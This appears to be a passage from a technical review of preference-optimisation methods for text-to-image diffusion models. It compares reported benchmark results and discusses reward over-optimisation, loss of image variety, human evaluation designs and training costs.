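| Model | GenEval before | GenEval after | T2I-CompBench before | T2I-CompBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.425 | 0.505 | 0.315 | 0.382 |
| SDXL | 0.523 | 0.605 | 0.403 | 0.486 |
| SANA | 0.681 | 0.727 | 0.485 | 0.526 |
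| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 0.712 | 0.738 | 0.516 | 0.574 |

One table in the paper gives 0.372 instead of 0.382 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, probably a copying error. On SDXL, DDSPO's GenEval score was close to the 0.611 reached by IterComp, a method that relies on human annotation. Generating a separate losing image is not essential, since reusing an unrelated image with a shortened prompt still gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 a GenEval score of 0.489.

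For aesthetics, a language model rewrote each prompt to make the image less attractive. This version of DDSPO achieved about three quarters of the HPSv2 gain that DDSPO achieved with human comparisons, on both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL.

The preference in this procedure comes from the developer's assumption that fuller or better-written prompts produce better images, and from how the pretrained model responds to the change in prompt. No person chooses between images. The results therefore depend on how the prompt is degraded. Deleting tokens worked best for prompt match, and the aesthetic rewriting worked best for HPSv2. The method also cannot teach a distinction that changing the prompt does not produce in the pretrained model's outputs. If the model draws deformed hands under both prompts, the difference between its outputs contains little information about how to draw normal hands.

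### A finite target for each image

Logistic losses reward an ever-wider gap between winner and loser, so they set no endpoint for the departure from the reference. Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, set one for each image in a list. Their method, LAIR, scores all $N$ images for a prompt and converts the scores into shares $p_i$ that add up to one. An image's weight is $w_i = p_i - 1/N$, which is positive if its share is above average. The loss is

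$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i s_i + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i^2, \qquad s_i = \omega_t\,(e^i_{\text{ref}} - e^i_\theta).$$

The quantity $s_i$ measures how much better the trained model denoises image $i$ than the reference does. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives the target $s_i^* = N w_i/(2\lambda)$. For shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and $\lambda = 0.5$, the targets are 0.6, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.6. The reference is still the zero point, but the loss now specifies how far above or below zero each $s_i$ should be. The target is the same at every noise level, so LAIR copies an image's score to all denoising steps.

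Wang and colleagues trained on Pick-a-Pic images but replaced the human choices with PickScore's ratings. GenEval scores rose from 42.4 to 51.4 per cent on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 55.1 to 59.2 per cent on SDXL. Diffusion-DPO reached 43.3 and 57.2 per cent on the same two models, but it used the human labels, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss function.

Longer lists improved results only slightly. On 100 prompts, training with at most two images per list gave a PickScore of 21.89, compared with 21.95 with up to 30. Training only on which image was best also preserved most of the improvement on the full benchmark, although using the complete scores did slightly better.

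The strength of the penalty mattered more:

| $\lambda$ | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 21.32 | 0.570 |
| 0.00025 | 21.95 | 0.748 |
| 0.00125 | 21.73 | 0.534 |

The middle row uses the 100-prompt scores that Wang and colleagues report for this setting elsewhere, because their comparison of $\lambda$ repeats the setting's full-benchmark scores. Both a weaker and a stronger penalty gave worse results with either set of figures, so a developer who uses a finite target must still choose how far it should lie from the reference.

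## Checking whether the training worked

A trained model's score means little without the untrained model's score on the same test. Liang and colleagues and Ren and colleagues both compared SPO with D3PO on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and their aesthetic scores rank the two methods in opposite orders:

| | SPO paper | TailorPO paper |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 5.37 | 5.79 |
| D3PO | 5.53 | 6.46 |
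| SPO | 5.89 | 5.89 |
| Test prompts | 500 varied prompts from Pick-a-Pic | 45 animal prompts, the same as in training |
| Scorer that trained D3PO | PickScore | The aesthetic scorer |
| Scorer that trained SPO | SPO's own | SPO's own |

### Why the ranking reversed

The two scores of 5.89 for SPO match only by coincidence. In the SPO paper, SPO gained 0.52 over the untrained model and D3PO gained 0.16. In the TailorPO paper, SPO gained 0.10 and D3PO gained 0.67.

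The test prompts explain little of this. In the TailorPO paper, Ren and colleagues also tested their models, which were trained on animal prompts, on 500 complex prompts, and D3PO still gained 0.45 and SPO 0.10. The scorer used in training better explains D3PO's results. Ren and colleagues trained D3PO with the same aesthetic scorer they later used to test it, whereas Liang and colleagues trained it with PickScore, which also rewards matching the prompt.

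SPO's small gain needs another explanation, since it used its own scorer both times. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization*, the LPO paper, tested SPO's released model and found a gain of 0.46, close to the original result. Ren and colleagues ran SPO's released code and got about a fifth of that gain. Training on a few animal prompts may have limited the gain, but no experiment has isolated the cause.

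Even before preference training, the model's score varies between papers. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 5.37 in the SPO paper, 5.47 in the LPO paper and 5.69 in the TailorPO paper. That spread is twice the gain Liang and colleagues report for D3PO. Differences in guidance strength, random seeds or prompts could contribute.

Copying a competitor's score from an earlier paper is risky because the untrained model's score can differ between tests. The LPO paper takes D3PO's ImageReward score of −0.124 from Liang and colleagues and lists it beside its own score of 0.008 for the untrained model. This makes D3PO appear to have made the model worse, although it improved the score from −0.163 in the original test. Similarly, Ren and colleagues compare TailorPO's aesthetic score of 6.05 with a copied 5.89 for SPO, but SPO gained 0.52 over its own team's untrained score, while TailorPO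 gained 0.36 over its team's.

Retesting released models helps, but it does not always settle which model is better. Liang and colleagues found that SPO beat Diffusion-DPO on ImageReward, with scores of 0.171 and 0.112. The LPO paper used the same 500 prompts and 20 denoising steps, but found Diffusion-DPO ahead, 0.302 to 0.168.

### Testing with the scorer used for training

A scorer only approximates what people like, and training pushes the model towards high scores even where the scorer is wrong. Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026) call this reward hacking or over-optimisation in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*. A test with the same scorer repeats its mistakes and counts the results as improvements.

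Ren and colleagues used TailorPO with gradient guidance to train a separate model on each of four scorers, then tested each model on all four. The first row gives the untrained model's scores, and the other rows give each trained model's change from those scores. Changes on the scorer used for training are in bold.

| | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before training | 5.79 | 0.65 | 27.51 | 20.20 |
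| Change, trained on the aesthetic scorer | **+1.17** | +0.39 | +0.12 | +0.14 |
| Change, trained on ImageReward | +0.22 | **+0.61** | +0.50 | +0.01 |
| Change, trained on HPSv2 | −0.34 | +0.27 | **+0.52** | −0.16 |
| Change, trained on PickScore | +0.15 | +0.18 | +0.20 | **+0.48** |

Training on the aesthetic scorer raised the aesthetic score by 1.17, but the average change from training on the other three scorers was close to zero. PickScore shows the same pattern. The results for ImageReward and HPSv2 are more encouraging, because training on other scorers produced, on average, about half the gain of training on them directly. The clearest warning comes from the model trained on HPSv2, whose aesthetic score and PickScore both fell.

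The scorer used for evaluation can differ from the one used in training and still be closely related to it. SPO's training scorer starts as a copy of PickScore, and LPO's is trained on the Pick-a-Pic comparisons also used to train PickScore. A high PickScore is therefore weaker evidence that either method worked than a high ImageReward score would be.

### When the images start to look alike

Scorers rate images one at a time, so they cannot detect when a model has converged on a narrow range of high-scoring images, for example with one glossy style or the same overexposed lighting. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this convergence "preference mode collapse" in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*.

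Their benchmark, DivGenBench, has 800 prompts for each of four aspects of variety:

- **Faces.** A face-recognition network turns each face into a vector, and the measure is the average cosine similarity between pairs. Lower values mean more varied faces.
- **Style.** Each generated image retrieves its nearest neighbour from a collection of real paintings. The measure estimates how much of the collection the model covers, relative to a second set of real paintings.
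- **Layout.** An object detector finds the objects in several images from one prompt. The measure is one minus the average overlap of their positions.
- **Tone.** The measure adds up the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast across images.

The prompts for faces, style and tone specify features such as arched eyebrows or Rococo painting, so those three measures show whether a model still follows varied instructions. Only the layout measure shows how much images differ when the prompt stays the same.

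Chen and colleagues trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2.1 as the reward. D²-Align is their own remedy.

| Model | HPSv2.1 | Face similarity (lower is better) | Style | Layout | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

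Flow-GRPO reached the highest reward but had the least variety on every measure, and it lost three quarters of its style coverage. Its GenEval score also fell from 0.663 to 0.517. Adding CLIP as a second reward raised style coverage to 0.133 and tone to 0.316, but both were still below the untrained model's scores.

D²-Align corrects the scorer instead of restraining the generator. Chen and colleagues noticed that adding "realistic" to the prompt lowered HPSv2.1's score for glossy images. They replaced the word with a trainable vector $b$, which shifts the scorer's representation $e$ of the prompt:

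$$\tilde e = e_- + \omega\,(e_+ - e_-), \qquad e_\pm = \operatorname{normalize}(e \pm b), \qquad \omega = 1.5.$$

They first freeze the generator and train $b$ for 3,000 steps to maximise the adjusted score of the generator's own images. They then freeze $b$ and train the generator on the adjusted score. This preserves variety, plausibly because the adjusted scorer already gives high scores to what the pretrained model produces, so training pushes the generator less towards a new style.

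The table overstates how much the correction contributes. D²-Align trained the generator for only 20 steps, while the two GRPO methods trained it for 300, and D²-Align ended with a lower HPSv2.1 score than either. SRPO, which also trained for 20 steps, matched or beat the untrained model on three of the four measures too. Two comparisons give better evidence of the correction's effect. D²-Align did worse throughout without it, and DanceGRPO kept a better balance of quality and variety when Chen and colleagues added the trained vector.

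Developers cannot monitor this collapse through the policy's entropy, the usual measure of randomness in reinforcement learning. A Gaussian denoising step in $d$ dimensions has entropy

$$H = \frac{d}{2}\log(2\pi e\,\sigma_t^2),$$

which depends on the fixed noise level and not on the trained weights. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) confirms this for GRPO on flow models, where entropy stayed constant while the variety of the images and the variance of their rewards both fell.

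### Comparing methods at the same reward

A method can preserve variety just by training less, so a fair comparison holds the reward fixed. Yan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with several methods until each reached an aesthetic score near 6.0, then compared the models on 12 other measures. LPIPS is the average perceptual distance between images, so higher values mean more variety. The FID column has no entry for the untrained model, presumably because FID measures distance from that model's images.

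| Method | Aesthetic score | PickScore | ImageReward | FID (lower is better) | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.514 | 21.29 | 0.916 | – | 0.646 |
| DDPO | 6.004 | 20.99 | 0.897 | 95.15 | 0.601 |
| DPOK | 5.959 | 21.12 | 0.793 | 63.31 | 0.643 |
| D3PO | 5.970 | 21.10 | 0.829 | 72.37 | 0.640 |
| Staged rewards | 5.967 | 21.56 | 0.998 | 49.36 | 0.653 |

DDPO, DPOK and D3PO all raised the aesthetic score but lowered both PickScore and ImageReward. Measured by LPIPS, D3PO lost very little variety and DDPO lost more. Yan and colleagues' staged method improved on the untrained model on every metric where a comparison is possible. This improvement is stronger evidence for the method than its training speed, although the result comes from the method's own developers and from a single target score.

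*iADD* (2026) compares methods on diversity at a fixed reward and on reward at a fixed diversity. In its tests, a KL penalty reduced reward hacking, but the penalised version did not perform as well as the paper's own method without a penalty.

Other methods reward variety directly. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* describes DiverseGRPO, which groups similar images and gives a larger bonus to images in smaller groups. It also strengthens the KL penalty at early steps. DiverseGRPO increased a standard diversity score by 13 to 18 per cent without a loss of quality. *GARDO* multiplies the advantage of good images by a factor that grows with their distance from the rest of the group. The main result tables for SPO, TailorPO and LPO contain no measure of variety, so their aesthetic gains could have come with some undetected collapse.

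### What the human studies can show

Human raters provide a check that doesn't depend on any scorer, but the studies are small and ask different questions:

| Method under test | Raters | Prompts | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3PO | 5 per image | 300 | Best of four models |
| SPO | 10 | 300 | One of two models, or a draw |
| TailorPO | 10 | 45, with five images each | One of two models, or a draw |
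| LPO | 5 experts | 200 | Comparison with other methods |
| D²-Align, quality | 20 | 100 | Best of five models |
| D²-Align, variety | 20 | 80 sets of images | Best of five models |

The percentages are not comparable across these designs because the number of models differs. SPO won 52.8 per cent against Diffusion-DPO alone. D²-Align won 48.2 per cent of overall votes in a comparison of five models, where random choice would give each one 20 per cent.

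The number of prompts limits precision more than the number of votes does, because ten people judging the same pair of images are all influenced by the quirks of that pair. If we count each of SPO's 300 prompts as one independent vote, its lead of 26 percentage points in general preference has a margin of error of about 10 points. Its lead in matching the prompt was 9 points, with a margin of about 9, so that result is hard to distinguish from a tie.

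TailorPO's study has a more serious limitation, because its 225 image pairs come from the 45 animal prompts used in training. It therefore shows how well the model learned those prompts. If raters tend to favour the same method for all five images of a prompt, the effective sample is closer to 45 than to 225. However, Ren and colleagues hid which method had made each image and randomised the order, which prevents a simple bias towards their own method. Yan and colleagues report high win rates in their main text without saying how many people took part.

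Human raters also cannot detect a loss of variety from single images, so Chen and colleagues ran a second study. When judging variety of tone, raters chose D²-Align in 33.7 per cent of cases, the untrained FLUX model in 26.7 per cent, DanceGRPO in 10.3 per cent and Flow-GRPO in 7.7 per cent.

### Checks on individual denoising steps

Giving every step equal credit also works well, so good final images do not prove that a method assigned credit correctly. To test the labels directly, we draw two candidates from one noisy sample at a given step, complete each many times with the current model, and check whether the candidate labelled as better has the higher average reward. Random labels would match the reward ranking half the time, so the labels carry information at the steps where they match it more often than that.

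Comparing two candidates by the average reward of their completions takes many completions. Suppose the rewards of each candidate's completions have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the two candidates' true averages differ by 0.05. With 100 completions each, the standard error of the measured difference is 0.042, almost as large as the difference. Reducing the error to half the difference takes roughly 290 completions each. Using the same random noise for both candidates' completions can reduce the number needed.

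Developers should repeat the test during training, because Ren and colleagues found that the errors in TailorPO's estimated scores changed as training went on. At step 12, the average error in the aesthetic score fell to 3.5 per cent after 10,000 training samples, then rose to 13.3 per cent after 40,000. The error for compressibility rose slightly at first, then fell to 15.7 per cent, below its starting level.

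For a scorer that estimates its own uncertainty, such as the one in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, we could use the same completions to check whether its confidence falls by the right amount as noise increases. Copied labels take more work to check because the winner and loser start each step from different noisy samples. We have to complete the samples from before and after each step to estimate that step's advantage, then check whether the winner's advantage is larger.

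A second check is to plot the log-ratios of winners and losers separately at each timestep. A preference loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, which can widen even when winners and losers both become less likely. The table shows a one-dimensional example with $\sigma = 0.2$, where each pair is two samples from the reference model and the higher one is the winner. The trained model's mean moves further in the winner's direction with each row.

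| Shift of the mean | Average log-ratio, winner | Average log-ratio, loser | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.16 | −0.41 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | +0.06 | −1.06 | 1.13 |
| 0.3 | −0.28 | −1.97 | 1.69 |

The gap grows steadily, but by the third row the model generates even the winning samples less often than the reference does. On a real model, both curves falling would suggest that training is moving the model away from good samples as well as bad ones. Log-ratios also grow as $\sigma_t$ shrinks, so a peak at the late steps may reflect the noise schedule rather than a larger change in the model. Plotting the distance between the two models' means alongside the log-ratios separates these effects.

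Changing the number of sampling steps tests whether the improvement depends on the exact noise levels used in training. SPO, for example, trains with 20 steps. Liang and colleagues tested SDXL on GenEval with 50 steps, and LPO's developers did so with 20. In both tests, SPO and Diffusion-DPO improved the match to the prompt, and Diffusion-DPO improved it more. In SDPO's experiments, however, the PickScore gains that D3PO and DDPO showed at eight steps disappeared at one step. Developers who train with a random sampler should also test with the noise switched off if users will generate images that way.

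### Counting the full cost

Training times depend on what the developers include. The LPO paper separates the cost of the scorer from the cost of training the generator, in A100 GPU hours:

| Starting model | Method | Scorer | Generator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SPO | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| | LPO | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| SDXL | SPO | 116 | 118 | 234 |
| | LPO | 52 | 40 | 92 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, LPO trains six times as fast as SPO if we count only the generator's training time, and 3.5 times as fast if we include the scorer's. The second figure applies to a developer starting from nothing. Someone who already has a suitable scorer needs to train only the generator, as when LPO's developers reused their Stable Diffusion 1.5 scorer to train version 2.1.

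The speedup also depends on which estimate of Diffusion-DPO's training time is used. On SDXL, SPO trains 21 times as fast as Diffusion-DPO by Liang and colleagues' estimate, but only 11 times as fast by the LPO paper's.

Counts of training images or update steps can leave out much of the work. SPO decodes and scores four candidates at about 15 steps, or roughly 60 images per trajectory, while D3PO needs a judgement on only the finished image. GPU hours also leave out human labelling. D3PO's prompt-matching experiment used 40,000 newly labelled pairs, and Diffusion-DPO relies on a public collection of more than 800,000. TailorPO uses an existing scorer, but someone had to collect the data for it.

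Speed comparisons also need a common starting point and target. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* lists a method that raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.95 in 90 GPU hours, 4.6 times as efficiently as Flow-GRPO. But it gives Flow-GRPO's starting GenEval score as 0.63, so the size of the improvement is weak evidence of which method is better.

Yan and colleagues measure the hours needed to reach a fixed PickScore, which is more informative than counting updates. They report 36.7 per cent faster convergence, but that figure is the reduction in time, which corresponds to a 58 per cent increase in speed. PickScore was also the training reward in this test, so a method could reach the target sooner by exploiting the scorer's mistakes.
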